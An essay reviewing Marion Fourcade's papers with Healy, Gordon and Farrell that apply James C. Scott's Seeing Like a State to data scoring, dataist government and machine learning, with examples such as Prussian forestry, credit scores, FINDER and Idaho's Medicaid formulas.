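# Marion Fourcade's use of James C. Scott's Seeing Like a State to analyse algorithms

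## Scott's argument about states, and the three papers that take it up

Marion Fourcade is a sociologist at the University of California, Berkeley, who studies how institutions classify people and things. Between 2017 and 2023 she published three papers, each with a different co-author, that apply James C. Scott's argument about governments in *Seeing Like a State* (1998) to digital data and algorithms. Scott, a political scientist at Yale, wanted to know why so many well-meant state schemes of the twentieth century, such as Soviet collective farms and forced resettlement in Tanzania, ended badly.

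Fourcade wrote the earliest of the papers, *Seeing Like a Market* (2017), with the sociologist Kieran Healy. They argue that modern organisations are under pressure to collect all the data they can, and that the scores and rankings computed from those data become a form of capital for the individuals who hold them. *Learning Like a State* (2020), which Fourcade wrote with the law professor Jeffrey Gordon, returns to the subject of government. They describe a "dataist state", in which the available data increasingly drive policy, and warn that it may be less accountable than the state it replaces. The latest paper, *The Moral Economy of High-Tech Modernism* (2023), written with the political scientist Henry Farrell, concerns machine learning, in which computers derive rules for sorting or predicting from data instead of following rules written by a person. Farrell and Fourcade argue that these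 methods classify people, as a bureaucracy does, and also allocate things among them in a self-adjusting way, as a market does.

### How officials make a society legible

Scott begins with the ignorance of premodern rulers, whose officials had only a rough idea of who lived in the country, what land they held and what it yielded. Villagers measured grain and passed on land by customs that made sense locally but baffled anyone sent from the capital. This ignorance hurt both rulers and subjects. In seventeenth-century France, no community paid more than a third of what it owed under the main land tax, and the crown made up the difference through forced loans, the sale of offices and, worst of all, the billeting of troops in towns, which often ruined the towns.

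Officials got out of this position by imposing standard categories through uniform weights and measures, land registers and censuses. Scott calls the result legibility. A population or place is legible once officials have named, counted and sorted it so that a distant authority can act on it. In 1849, for example, the Spanish governor of the Philippines wanted a complete list of taxpayers, so he ordered Filipinos to take permanent surnames from an official catalogue. Local officials gave the names out by the page, and whole towns ended up with surnames beginning with the same letter.

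A register like this leaves out nearly everything about the people in it, just as a map leaves out nearly everything about a place, and Scott doesn't object to that. He is interested in what happens when people with power then change the place to match the map.

Scott's model case is scientific forestry, which developed in Prussia and Saxony between about 1765 and 1800. Wood was growing scarce, and the crown wanted a predictable income from its forests. Johann Gottlieb Beckmann surveyed a sample plot and had assistants walk across it side by side, marking every tree with a nail in one of five colours, according to its size. Each man started with a known number of nails, so subtracting those he had left gave the number of trees he had marked. Mathematicians then calculated the saleable wood in a standardised tree, the *Normalbaum*, of each size, and compiled tables of growth. Foresters could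 use these to estimate the yield of an entire forest. The tables left out fodder, medicinal bark, kindling and game, as well as the peasants who lived partly off them.

Until then the foresters had only described the forest. Now they cleared the underbrush, reduced the number of species (often to one) and planted trees of the same age in straight rows. This made the real forest nearly as easy to count as the one on paper, and an inexperienced crew could work it by following a few rules. Norway spruce, the favourite species, gave very large profits in its first rotation, which could last eighty years, but problems appeared in the second. Scott quotes an estimate that pure spruce lost 20 to 30 per cent of its production over two or three generations. The first crop had drawn on soil that the old mixed forest had built up, and without dead wood and litter that soil grew thinner. Pests that specialised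 in spruce multiplied, and storms felled whole stands. Foresters tried to restore some of what they had removed by adding nesting boxes for birds and ant colonies that schoolchildren looked after, but they still planted a single species.

Scott calls the forest a metaphor, but it has an obvious limit because people, unlike trees, react to how they are measured. In his essay for a 2010 symposium in Cato Unbound, an online magazine of the libertarian Cato Institute, Scott gives the example of the French tax on doors and windows. Counting openings from the street was an easy way to estimate the size of a house. Peasants responded by building houses with as few openings as possible, and by Scott's account their health suffered for more than a century.

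### Four conditions for disaster

Scott argues that the worst episodes in the book required four things together. He says explicitly that legibility itself is not to blame.

One is the administrative ordering of nature and society, which is the work of surveyors, census takers and foresters just described. Another is an ideology he calls high modernism, the belief that experts can redesign society by rational plan. Scott distinguishes it from science. High modernists borrowed the prestige of science without its scepticism, and they tended to judge a city or farm by whether it looked orderly. There must also be an authoritarian state, willing to use its full coercive power to carry out the design. Finally, the society on the receiving end must be too weak to resist, usually after war, revolution or economic collapse. (A later chapter of the book counts only three conditions, because there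 Scott folds the ordering of society into high modernism. The longer list is more useful here, since it separates the tools from the ambition.)

Scott thinks even high modernism could spur reform where planners had to bargain with organised citizens. He regards legibility by itself as an ordinary tool of government, on which welfare and public health depend as much as policing does. His 2010 essay gives the example of a road between Durham and Guilford, Connecticut. People in Durham call it the Guilford Road, people in Guilford call it the Durham Road, and several other towns nearby have a Durham Road too. The local names work well in everyday use, but when someone injured in a crash has to tell an ambulance where to go, it helps a great deal that the state calls the road Route 77.

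Hiding from the state does not protect everyone, either. In the symposium, the economist Brad DeLong replied to Scott by describing how great landowners in the sixth-century Roman Empire hired soldiers away from the frontier and used them to bully their tenants. The emperor Justinian could not stop this, partly because he could not see what was happening in the countryside. Scott accepted the point, writing that local practices often include oppression and that legibility is a capacity whose value depends on how it is used.

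### Metis, and why plans fail

The four conditions explain how a bad plan gets carried out. To explain why the plan is bad, Scott uses the Greek word *metis* for practical knowledge that people gain by long experience in one setting and that rules and statistics capture poorly. For example, captains who have crossed an ocean hand over the wheel to a harbour pilot who knows the sandbars and currents of that port, knowledge that would be of little use in another.

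Scott's favourite illustration is a piece of advice that, according to legend, Squanto gave to European settlers in New England: plant corn when the oak leaves are the size of a squirrel's ear. Oak leaves grow earlier or later depending on local conditions, so the advice adjusts to each place. An almanac gives a fixed date, but the right date differs between valley and hillside and between the coast and inland. Its publisher therefore has to choose a late, safe date, and the farmer loses growing time.

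Formal plans depend on this sort of knowledge but make no provision for it. As proof, Scott cites the work-to-rule strike, in which employees nearly halt production by following every regulation exactly. In a long dispute at the equipment maker Caterpillar, workers went back to the procedures the engineers had specified and dropped the quicker ones they had worked out for themselves. Soviet collective farming similarly survived because farmers worked tiny private plots and took time and equipment from the state sector. When planners are strong enough to suppress such improvisation, they remove what was making the plan work. Scott describes a similar problem in early attempts to run machine tools by numerical control. The designers had left out the small adjustments an experienced machinist makes for temperature or a worn part, and one operator said the system could produce only scrap automatically.

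Scott is less sentimental about this kind of knowledge than his reputation suggests. Guilds, and men in general, have often kept it to themselves, and nobody who can afford a washing machine misses the skill of scrubbing clothes on a stone. A Malaysian neighbour of his once saved a mango tree by breeding black ants to drive off the red ones, which took years of watching ants. Scott has no doubt that the man would have used a cheap pesticide if the local shop had sold one.

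### Scott, Hayek and the market

Scott's argument that planners lack local knowledge sounds like an argument for free markets. DeLong (1999), in *Seeing One's Intellectual Roots*, predicted that every economist would read *Seeing Like a State* as the final stage of the Austrian school's long fight against central planning. Friedrich Hayek, the school's best-known member, had argued that no planner could gather the knowledge scattered among millions of people, and that prices let those people coordinate without a planner.

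Scott wrote in his introduction that large-scale capitalism homogenises and simplifies just as much as the state, except that "for capitalists, simplification must pay". His chapter on metis gives the example of contract chicken farming. The company supplies the chicks, specifies the building, the feed and the timetable, and buys back the birds that meet its standard. A single specialist can inspect a hundred farms because the contract has made them alike. Scott says commercial and bureaucratic logic were the same thing even in the German forest.

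So when Fourcade and Healy move from states to firms, they extend an idea already in Scott's book. But the firms Scott describes mostly standardise their suppliers and workers, whereas Fourcade and Healy write about firms that sort individuals into categories of "taste, riskiness or worth".

The thought was underdeveloped, though. The political theorist Jacob Levy complained in Cato Unbound that Scott had never said when markets flatten social life by themselves and when they do it with the state's help. Levy observed that a high price for land puts pressure on a farmer to sell, but not the kind of pressure that the Union Army put on American Indians.

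Reamer (2024), in *Markets and Metis*, fills part of this gap by comparing Scott with Hayek. Hayek compared the price system to a set of dials, because each producer watches a few numbers and adjusts, as an engineer would. Reamer points out that this is itself a kind of legibility, which works because a price leaves almost everything out. Someone who buys eggs from a neighbour can see how the hens live, but a supermarket gives them only a price and a vague label. Hayek thought that prices pass on only the most essential information, but Reamer replies that what counts as essential is open to political dispute.

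Reamer also finds that Hayek and Scott were discussing different kinds of knowledge. Hayek's examples, such as knowing where there is surplus stock, are facts that are easy to write down, while Scott's metis is skill. Prices help people use scattered facts, but the competition that comes with them can wipe out a skilled practice that looks inefficient in the short run. On this reading, Hayek cared more about using knowledge than about preserving it.

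Reamer thinks Scott and Hayek disagree most deeply about the corporation. Scott borrows from the economist Stephen Marglin the claim that owners may prefer a less efficient way of working if it gives them more control, since they cannot collect the profit from work they cannot supervise. Hayek would answer that employees can leave and that badly organised firms fail. That holds only while markets stay competitive, and Scott doubted that they do. He granted in 2010 that Hayek's case was strong for small proprietors, but he thought large firms constantly used lobbying and law to turn uncertain profits into guaranteed ones. Reamer treats this as an empirical question and does not try to settle it.

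The comparison between prices and legibility seems only partly right. A price does discard information, but nobody at the centre reads all the prices in order to rearrange the people behind them. A company with inspectors and standard contracts is much closer to Scott's official. In the symposium, the technology writer Timothy Lee made a further reply on Hayek's side. He argued that all large-scale cooperation discards information, and that the advantage of markets is that rival standards compete, so a grower can make money by offering a better tomato than the rubbery standard one. Lee was answering a blog post by Henry Farrell, who had used Scott to argue that global markets destroy the local knowledge Hayek prized. Farrell published his paper with Fourcade thirteen years later.

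### Is coercion the real culprit?

Lee also raised a more serious objection, arguing that Scott's cases were distinctive because officials forced people to accept the new names and boundaries. He thought standardisation without force was quite different, and gave the example of the internet, where every machine has a numerical address and anyone can find anything, "but only if they want to be found". If he is right, the lesson of Scott's book is about authoritarian power and hardly applies to firms that keep records on their customers.

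Scott already concedes much of this, since an authoritarian state is one of his four conditions and he says the full disaster does not happen without it. But coercion cannot replace the other conditions. A ruler can billet soldiers on a town without knowing who owns what, but he needs that knowledge to collectivise its farms household by household. Force also explains why nobody could stop a plan, but not why the plan failed. The spruce forests, for example, declined because of what the foresters had left out.

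Lee's example is also dated. In 2010 he could describe the internet as a place where people chose how visible to be. By 2017 Fourcade and Healy were writing about "information dragnets" that gather huge quantities of data on individuals, who may have little say in whether their data is collected. These dragnets make people legible with much less open force than in Scott's cases, and often with no state official involved.

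It also means that Fourcade and her co-authors cannot simply adopt Scott's conclusion. A firm that scores its customers in a working democracy meets the first of his conditions and perhaps the second. By Scott's reasoning, that is not enough to cause a catastrophe like collectivisation, so any harm described in the three papers must be of another kind, and Fourcade and her co-authors have to explain how it happens.

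## Seeing Like a Market: how firms make people legible for profit

In *Seeing Like a Market*, Fourcade and Healy describe a harmful new kind of inequality. Firms score people from their digital records and use the scores to decide what to offer them and at what price. Those who do badly then look as if they deserve it. This inequality builds up through ordinary decisions about loans, insurance, flats and jobs, and needs no authoritarian state or master plan.

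"Seeing Like a Market" takes little from Scott beyond its title. In their introduction, Fourcade and Healy compare the classification systems of the digital economy with his "administrative designs", since both give organisations new ways of knowing people and getting value from them. They add that the designers often have a "high modernist" belief that technology can include everyone for the good of humanity. They don't discuss metis or Scott's four conditions. Even the word "legible" appears in a passage about the German sociologist Max Weber, who saw that markets and bureaucracies both tend to use rules and measures.

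The theory draws mainly on Weber's account of class, Pierre Bourdieu's account of capital, and the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan's argument about why organisations do what they do.

### Collecting first and asking why later

Meyer and Rowan argued in 1977 that organisations often adopt a practice because it makes them look properly run, whether or not it helps with the work. Fourcade and Healy apply this to data. Firms collect it because professionals recommend it, other firms do it, and technology makes it possible. Fourcade and Healy consider the last of these pressures the strongest, and they call the result the data imperative. Firms gather all the data they can, often far more than they can analyse, assuming it will be valuable one day. A firm that doesn't know what to do with its records can turn to data brokers, who merge records from many sources into lists and individual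 profiles.

The officials Scott describes counted trees or windows because they wanted timber or tax, whereas a firm under the data imperative collects data first and looks for a purpose afterwards.

Records are of limited use, though, until someone can tell which belong to the same person. In the United States, the government solved that problem without quite meaning to. The Social Security number began in the 1930s as a way to track the earnings of workers in the new pension scheme. The tax authorities adopted it in the early 1960s, Medicare in 1965 and the armed forces in 1969. From 1970 the law required banks, credit unions and securities dealers to collect it from their customers. At every stage the government insisted that it did not want a national identity system, but after about sixty years it had one in practice. Credit bureaus could now use the number to follow a borrower from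 one bank to another. The government also funded much of the early internet, whose protocols identify devices. Firms later linked the devices to people through accounts, card numbers and addresses.

Firms rely on the kind of state legibility Scott describes to identify people. The Social Security number helped American firms do this, roughly as the Spanish governor's catalogue of surnames helped his tax collectors. The governor wanted to make Filipinos legible to his own officials, but the US government ended up making its citizens legible to private companies too.

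### Dragnet, score and intervention

Fourcade and Healy divide what happens next into three steps, starting with the dragnet, and give a case for each. In 2013 Edward Snowden leaked documents about global surveillance by the US National Security Agency (NSA). The agency had collected more than almost any critic had feared, but it was far from clear that its analysts could make sense of so much material.

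A score makes such material usable. The main example is the American credit score, which lenders designed to help decide on loans and which employers and landlords later adopted as a sign of general trustworthiness. The firm then intervenes, using what it knows to change what people do. In 2014, Facebook and an academic collaborator published a test of whether they could make emotions spread among friends on the site. The backlash was much larger than the effect, which was very small, even though social media firms run tests on their users all the time.

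Two of these cases are rather weak evidence of powerful machinery. The NSA struggled to use its data, and Facebook barely changed anyone's mood. Only credit scoring had clearly altered people's lives by 2017. Even there, Fourcade and Healy note, the 2008 crash showed that lenders sometimes used the scores as a ritual when it suited them.

They are more convincing on how the classifier's position has changed. The old classifier "was outside, looking in", so a firm guessed at people's tastes from general information and often got them wrong. The new one "is inside, looking around". The firm runs the app, the payment system or the fitness tracker, so it records what people do as they do it and can reclassify them when their behaviour changes. Scott's officials were nearly always outsiders, and a census taker could observe people only during visits.

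### Übercapital and classification situations

Bourdieu, a French sociologist, called familiarity with high culture, useful friends and recognised credentials forms of capital because, like money, they bring advantages. Fourcade and Healy add übercapital, the advantage a person holds through scores and rankings computed from digital records. It partly reflects the older forms, since people who score well tend to be doing well already. Unlike cultural capital, which is hard to measure, übercapital consists of measurements. It brings better prices, better service and more benefit of the doubt.

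A customer can quickly lose the benefit of the doubt. One of the authors tried to buy petrol in a poor part of Oakland, and her card company refused the payment. The clerk, who sounded resigned, told her that his station's location was probably to blame. The card worked a few minutes later, when she was back in Berkeley.

The other main concept goes back to an earlier paper on American credit, *Classification Situations* (2013). Weber thought people belong to the same class when they face the same chances in a market. Sociologists who followed him usually derived the classes from the property and skills people bring to the labour market. Fourcade and Healy look instead at the categories firms create, such as prime and subprime borrowers or gold and platinum customers. A classification situation is the market position, with its prices and opportunities, that a person shares with others whom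 firms have put in the same category. Firms set the cut-off points wherever they seem sensible or profitable.

Übercapital therefore measures how well a person scores, while a classification situation depends on what a firm can earn from people like her. A person who scores badly can still be profitable. Companies will pay a lot, for example, for lists of people with gambling problems or with chronic diseases that require medication.

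### Why a low score can be worth money

Suppose a lender makes two one-year loans of $1,000 and loses the entire sum if the borrower defaults. Anna has a 2 per cent risk of default and pays 8 per cent interest. On average the lender gets back 0.98 × $1,080 = $1,058.40, an expected profit of $58.40. Ben has a 15 per cent risk and pays 30 per cent interest. On average the lender gets back 0.85 × $1,300 = $1,105, an expected profit of $105. Before other costs, the lender can expect to earn nearly twice as much from Ben as from Anna, even though Ben's score is much worse.

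At Anna's rate, the lender would expect to lose $82 on Ben. A bank that charged everyone 8 per cent would turn him away. With the score, the lender can accept him at a higher rate, which is why in 2013 Fourcade and Healy described the credit market as both a levelling force and a source of new social differences.

The lender needs to charge people like Ben about 17.6 per cent to break even, and if other lenders compete for him, his rate should fall towards that figure, so the example doesn't prove that scoring leads to exploitation. But competition does little to help borrowers who take the first offer, and Fourcade and Healy point out that a firm with good enough data can predict who is most likely to be tempted by a bad deal.

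Some people are too poor to interest even predatory lenders, and they live mostly on cash. Fourcade and Healy call them the "lumpenscoretariat", after Marx's lumpenproletariat. The category is slightly at odds with the paper's later claim that nobody is in principle outside the market.

### From administration to profit

Scott's officials sorted people to administer them and these firms do it to make money, but the motives overlap, since French officials counted windows for the tax and the Prussian foresters wanted revenue. The firms differ more in how they treat variety. The foresters got rid of it because a uniform forest was easier to manage. A lender has good reason to keep it, because it uses the differences between Anna and Ben to decide what to charge each of them.

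Scott's explanation that schemes fail because they leave out too much does not easily apply to firms. A firm with a detailed and accurate picture of its customers may harm them more than one with a crude picture.

The harm also has a moral side, which has little counterpart in Scott. A score records behaviour, and people tend to think of behaviour as chosen, so a score looks like a verdict on character. If one borrower misses a payment through bad luck and another has a parent who pays the bill, the system counts the first as a poor choice and the second as a wise one. Fourcade and Healy argue that this makes the resulting inequality hard to contest politically, because everyone seems to get what they deserve. They present this as a tendency and do not test it, and they list how people experience being sorted as a question for further research.

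### Data as a gift

French peasants did without windows to keep their tax down. By contrast, Fourcade and Healy observe that people's ratings, comments and recommendations are "cheerfully fed to companies". Their paper also mentions court filings, property records and city fines, which brokers collect and resell without asking anyone. Still, much of the data comes from people who could have kept it to themselves, and Scott's book does little to explain why they share it.

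*A Maussian bargain* (2020), which Fourcade wrote with the sociologist Daniel Kluttz, draws on interviews and observation in the San Francisco Bay Area, where they had been studying the personal data business since 2015. The title refers to the French anthropologist Marcel Mauss, who argued that gifts create relationships and an obligation to give something back. Technology companies offer search, email and maps at no charge, and users give data in return without anyone naming a price. One company founder thought this was obviously fair, because users got the service for free and the company had to make money somehow. Fourcade and Kluttz argue that the appearance of a gift hides both the inequality between the two sides and the value of the data. It also matters that users feel they are giving to each other, as when they share photographs on Instagram because their friends are there.

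Fourcade and Healy open *The Ordinal Society* (2024) with this account and extend their argument from markets to politics and personal life. They argue that measurement and ranking now organise society as a whole. In the book they rename übercapital "eigencapital", a name they had suggested in 2017. They write that firms took some of the data covertly, but that people gave much of it "freely and even eagerly".

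The law professor Salomé Viljoen picks out two examples from the book in her review, *Every Relevant Detail* (2025). Facebook introduced the Like button in 2009 to replace written comments with something it could count. Users then asked for more buttons to express more feelings, and the company learned a little more about them from each new button. In 2015 the consortium that manages emojis added a choice of skin tones, because users wanted to see themselves represented. This also gave companies an unobtrusive way to collect data on race.

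Opting out takes a lot of work. Fourcade and Healy tell the story of Janet Vertesi, a sociologist who tried to keep her pregnancy out of all digital records. Her husband went to a pharmacy to buy $500 of gift cards with cash, which the couple meant to spend on a pushchair. The shop told him it had to report such purchases to the authorities.

Nitsan Chorev thinks the book is too lenient towards the companies. *The digitalizing process* (Chorev 2025) argues that people cannot weigh the drawbacks of a bargain when companies mislead them about it, and that regulation could make the terms quite different. Julien Migozzi, who has studied credit scoring in the South African housing market, contrasts the subprime borrower with the premium member in *From the subprime to the premium, from California to fascism?* (2025). Lenders classify the borrower against his will and on grounds he cannot see,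 while the member pays to join. This suggests a limit to the gift account. It explains why people hand over data, but someone who happily posts restaurant reviews may still have no say in how a lender classifies her.

### Where Scott went

Scott seems to play little direct part in *The Ordinal Society*. Bonnamy's 2025 review names Mauss, Weber and Bourdieu as the classics that anchor the book. Viljoen says that Fourcade and Healy refer to Scott, but she cites their 2017 article for this. The *Socio-Economic Review* published a symposium on the book, with three reviews and a reply, in which legibility comes up only in passing, when Juan Pablo Pardo-Guerra mentions "digital legibility" alongside merit and reputation. Chorev's review in the symposium gets closest to Scott's subject, without naming him, when she mentions India's biometric identity system. The system allowed the state to identify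 citizens who had no documents and pay them welfare. Scott made much the same point about road numbers and ambulances.

Viljoen doubts that the comparison with Scott is useful at all, and calls it "a bit odd". Nobody planned the ordinal society the way the German foresters planned their forests. Firms copied strategies that they associated with success, individuals enjoyed counting their likes, and what began as a reward became a pressure. A person with a score is both attracted to the numbers and coerced by them, whereas in Scott's cases the planner feels the attraction and other people are coerced. Viljoen gives the example of the *U.S. News* law school rankings. Administrators liked the rankings at first because they seemed to confirm their sense of status, but then found themselves competing on whatever the magazine measured.

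Her objection undermines the 2017 paper's title more than its theory, which hardly depends on Scott. It also fits the paper's conclusion, where Fourcade and Healy wrote that markets "see differently from states" and need a different sort of analysis.

### How much of it exists?

Fourcade and Healy admitted in 2017 that übercapital existed "mainly in potentia". Fully realising it would require combining the reach of the NSA, the credit score's acceptance across institutions and the ability of a company like Facebook or Google to act on individuals. So far there were only fragments, along with absurd product recommendations and terrible dates. They defended the concept by arguing that companies were putting enormous engineering effort into these problems, and that sociologists should be slow to assume the companies would fail.

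Eight years later, Chorev asked why anyone would want a single ranking of people, since a credit card company and a university want to know different things. In their reply to the symposium, Fourcade and Healy said they never predicted a single ranking. They argued that a credit score is only part of a person's eigencapital, just as a diploma is only part of her cultural capital.

This is consistent with the 2017 paper, but it makes the concept harder to test. If a person's standing depends on who is looking and why, it isn't obvious what übercapital adds to a list of her separate scores. The best answer in the reply is that online influence, for instance, already comes as a number, so people can convert it into money more readily than they can convert good taste.

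The sociologist Greta Krippner objected that although car insurers advertise prices based on how each customer brakes and corners, most insurance pricing still depends on groups defined by traits such as age, gender and marital status. Fourcade and Healy answer that the law allows insurers to keep using these groups, which reduces the incentive to change, and that the industry is catching up fast. They add that a set of groups with different prices and a set of individual scores are two forms of the same thing. That may be true mathematically, but it weakens the contrast they drew in 2017, because an insurer that prices by age and gender is still classifying customers from the outside.

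Viljoen also points out that firms make money from data in ways that don't depend on anyone's rank. Tesla can use drivers' records to make its cars safer or to train self-driving software, and any one driver's score hardly matters for those purposes.

### Ranking, inequality and the missing remedies

Even where the scoring works, it is not clear what is wrong with it. Viljoen asks whether the problem is the ranking or the underlying inequality. Some people attract more interest than others on dating apps, and she is reluctant to call that an injustice. A digital system that recreates racial inequality is unjust, but for the same reasons that racial inequality is unjust without computers. The distinction matters to her because the law can only help if it is clear what problem it is meant to fix.

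In the loan example, Ben's risk of default may come from low pay or insecure work. Abolishing the score would not make him a safer borrower, and it might leave him without a loan. Higher wages would help him more than a better algorithm. But the score itself harms him if a landlord uses it to turn him away, or if everyone, including Ben, takes it as a measure of his character. The 2017 paper provides the basis for this answer, although Fourcade and Healy never present it as an argument about justice.

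Fourcade and Healy explained why in *Tales of light and darkness* (2025), a reply to four other reviews of the book, including Migozzi's. Michelle Jackson observed that the book offers no remedies, and suggested either reforming the system from within or fighting over who owns the data and the algorithms. Hatim Rahman, who studies workers on online platforms, wanted to hear more about resistance. Fourcade and Healy reply that resistance is hard because people find these systems irresistible in use. The systems are also decentralised and steer behaviour directly, without having to persuade anyone, so they are hard to identify as a source of oppression. They cite the fight over Uber in Buenos Aires, which another reviewer, Juan del Nido, studied, as an example of how difficult it is to ban something that people badly want. They add that people busy improving their own position find it harder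 to imagine acting together.

As for remedies, they say they set aside moral indignation and policy detail to study how algorithms shape ideas about who deserves what. This describes their project fairly, but it doesn't show that remedies are out of reach. They accept that people often contest particular systems and sometimes get rid of them. In 2017 they listed signs of a reaction, such as the European Court of Justice's 2014 ruling on the right to be forgotten. In the symposium reply they trace the present system to the decision to pay for the web through advertising, and say things could have gone differently and still might. Hannah Bloch-Wehba, reviewing the book in Jotwell in March 2026, agrees that it gives lawyers a new vocabulary but no concrete tools. She still draws a practical warning from it that laws aimed at one company or one kind of harm may achieve less than lawmakers expect.

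Viljoen thinks perhaps only the state is big enough to stand up to these companies. She worries that critics who treat firms and public planners alike will weaken people's faith in collective action just when they need it. Fourcade and Healy ended the 2017 paper with a different worry, that governments short of money might end up seeing like a market too.

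## Learning Like a State: governing with categories found in data

Three years later, Fourcade took up that worry with Jeffrey Gordon in *Learning Like a State*. They argue that decades of cuts and anti-government politics have weakened Western states, which now collect data much as technology firms do and often hire those firms to help. Because this changes how officials learn about society, Fourcade and Gordon revise a central part of Scott's argument.

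The officials Scott describes could process very little information, so they sorted people into a few broad categories and often made people fit them. Fourcade and Gordon think that for a state with enough data, it is "no longer necessary to flatten society to make it legible", because software can record what people do and find categories in the records afterwards.

Suppose an employment office wants to know who will struggle to find work. In the states Scott describes, officials would define groups in advance, such as people over fifty, and count their members. A machine-learning system would instead form inductive categories by searching the records of past claimants for details that went with long unemployment. It might pick out people from certain postcodes who had a gap between their last two jobs and had missed an appointment. Nobody had thought of these people as a group before, and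 the group may change when new records arrive.

Fourcade and Gordon call a government that works like this a dataist state. They take the word from the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who uses "dataism" for the belief that the universe consists of flows of data. Officials in a dataist state see society this way and let the available data shape their goals. Unlike high modernists, they accept disorder as long as events match their predictions.

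### Brasilia and Toronto

Fourcade and Gordon illustrate the difference with cities. Planners designed Brasilia in Brazil and Chandigarh in India before anyone lived there. They put homes, shops and leisure in separate zones and made the streets wide enough for the heaviest traffic they expected. Their plans left out dark alleys and unnumbered shops, which officials would have found hard to monitor or even count.

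The contrasting case is a district that Sidewalk Labs, a sister company of Google, proposed for Toronto's waterfront. Sensors would feed data to an automated system that could assign a street to bicycles, pedestrians or priority vehicles as needed. Software would deliver food, sanitation and work space on demand. Planners would let city life begin, then adjust the streets to it. Fourcade and Gordon conclude that Scott's critique of high-modernist planning "would have been inapplicable" to the project.

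But they compare two real cities with a proposal. In *How the Law Makes Smart Cities Unaccountable*, Botero Arcila (2025) calls Sidewalk Toronto the largest smart-city project planned in North America or Europe, and the most notable failure. Sidewalk Labs withdrew on 7 May 2020 and blamed economic uncertainty, according to York University's *Sidewalk Labs Withdraws from Quayside Development Project* (2020). Nobody found out whether the streets would have adjusted as promised, or what residents could have done if they disliked the result.

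### Individual behaviour and the near future

Because the records describe what individuals do, dataist officials tend to explain social problems by individual behaviour and to solve them by changing that behaviour. They try to predict who will fall ill or go bankrupt and send help to those people, but leave the causes unchanged. Since anyone might be at risk, they have to watch everyone. Their predictions are mostly good only for the near future, so they react to indicators on a dashboard and make fewer long-term plans. They may start with a broad aim such as public health, but they derive more specific goals from the data.

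One of Fourcade and Gordon's examples is a pilot scheme that used Google searches to choose which restaurants to inspect. *Machine-learned epidemiology* (Sadilek, Caty and colleagues, 2018) describes the system, called FINDER. It identified searches that suggested food poisoning and looked up where the searchers had recently eaten, using the location histories of users who had agreed to share them. It then calculated the proportion of each restaurant's visitors who later made such searches. Every morning, health departments in Las Vegas and Chicago received a list of suspect restaurants and sent inspectors, who did not know whether FINDER had prompted the visit.

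The trial ran for a few months in each city in 2016 and 2017. Inspectors found 52.3 per cent of the 132 FINDER restaurants unsafe, about double the 24.7 per cent in 10,786 other inspections. The published claim that FINDER restaurants were 3.1 times as likely to be unsafe is based on a ratio of odds, adjusted for city and type of restaurant. FINDER also did better than customer complaints in Chicago, where 39.4 per cent of complaint inspections found an unsafe restaurant. In 38 per cent of cases, FINDER traced the illness to a meal before the most recent one, which is the one people tend to blame.

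This gives the revision some support. The health departments already classed restaurants as high, medium or low risk. Inspectors found 7.9 per cent of low-risk restaurants unsafe on ordinary visits, but found four of the nine low-risk restaurants picked out by FINDER to be unsafe. Nine restaurants are too few to prove much, but they show how data could reveal a fault in an official category.

Still, cities used FINDER only to decide where to send inspectors. The health code defined an unsafe restaurant, and the law still required regular inspections of every restaurant. Sadilek and colleagues recommend the system as a supplement. A city that relied on searches alone would have to wait for diners to fall ill. Fourcade and Gordon contrast FINDER with making every restaurant follow safety procedures from the start, and they accept that a city can do both.

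Their other example, taken from the technology critic Evgeny Morozov, is Italy's *redditometro*, or income meter, which tax officials use to compare what people spend with the income they declare. It may catch the owner of a small cash business who buys an expensive car, but it is useless against a billionaire with money in offshore trusts, because his spending is unlikely to exceed his declared income. The French window tax had a similar weakness, since it also measured what officials could easily see.

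China's social credit projects fit the theory less well. Fourcade and Gordon acknowledge that the authorities there measure people against an ideal of trustworthiness chosen in advance. The term "dataist state" thus covers both governments that look for goals in their data and governments that use data to enforce goals they already have. The second kind is much closer to Scott's high modernists.

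### Minting data

The state can collect data that firms cannot, because people have to deal with the state. Police stops, border checks, tax returns and school enrolment all create records that would not otherwise exist. Fourcade and Gordon call this minting, borrowing the idea from economists who argue that a government must spend its currency into the economy before it can collect any of it in tax. The state similarly creates data rather than just collecting what people already hold. Taxes often fall most heavily on the rich, but the poor may have to hand over the most data, for example to prove that they deserve a benefit.

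Firms build on data the state has created, much as banks create credit on top of state money. Many American data brokers began by digitising records from courthouses, vehicle-licensing offices and county tax assessors, and sometimes sold the results back to the government. School staff upload pupils' grades, attendance and test scores to commercial software. The company can then track how pupils use the software and try to sell their families a paid version.

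Governments also adopt categories from firms. In August 2019 the US Department of Homeland Security said it would use credit scores, which were designed for lenders, to help decide whether immigrants could get permanent residence (a green card).

Fourcade and Gordon worry that this weakens the case for government. If a state presents itself mainly as a provider of data and digital services, people will compare it with companies that provide them better. Companies also have the advantage of being able to rank customers and charge them different prices, while the state is legally expected to treat citizens equally.

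### The Idaho spreadsheet

A court can ask a civil servant to explain a decision. Fourcade and Gordon expect explanations to become harder to get as software takes over these decisions, because even experts often cannot explain how a machine-learning system reached its result. Officials can then truthfully say that the computer decided and that they don't know why, much as officials in Idaho could about a spreadsheet.

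The case concerned Medicaid, the public health insurance scheme for Americans on low incomes, which paid for the care of people with developmental disabilities. In 2012 some of them learned that the state had cut their budgets, often by 20 or 30 per cent. *Pitfalls of Artificial Intelligence Decisionmaking Highlighted In Idaho ACLU Case* (Stanley, 2017) reports that the resulting class action represented about 4,000 people. When their lawyer, Ritchie Eppink, asked the state how it had calculated the new amounts, it said the method was a trade secret. A federal court soon ordered the state to disclose the method, which was a set of formulas in Excel.

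Fourcade and Gordon blame gross mistakes on a simple spreadsheet, and say that the myth of an algorithm gave officials political cover. But in *Testimony of Ritchie Eppink* (2023), the lawyer told a Senate committee that a state employee had used statistical software to predict people's spending from their assessments and past spending, and had derived the formulas from that analysis. More than two-thirds of the records contained errors, gaps or implausible information. The budgets fell after the department reran the model. So the spreadsheet did contain rules derived from data, like a crude version of the systems that Fourcade and Gordon have in mind.

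Each official questioned said that another official understood the formulas, and the referrals went in a circle. In 2016 the court ruled the system unconstitutional. It found that the formulas would never produce an adequate budget for about 15 per cent of people, and that staff who reviewed the automated budgets had raised more than 60 per cent of them. By then, the plaintiffs' side had spent over $40,000 on experts and 2,000 hours on legal work. The dispute moved to a replacement system, and in 2023, according to the ACLU of Idaho, a federal judge again refused to let the state keep its procedures secret.

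People could have understood the Idaho formulas, but the state hid them, and nobody inside it had taken responsibility for knowing how they worked. Better law can help with both problems. Legal scholars have proposed oversight boards within agencies and regular comparisons between automated and human decisions. Fourcade and Gordon call such proposals a good start, but they add that an agency might justify every decision from the data it holds without ever having to justify collecting that data.

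### Could there be another high-modernist disaster?

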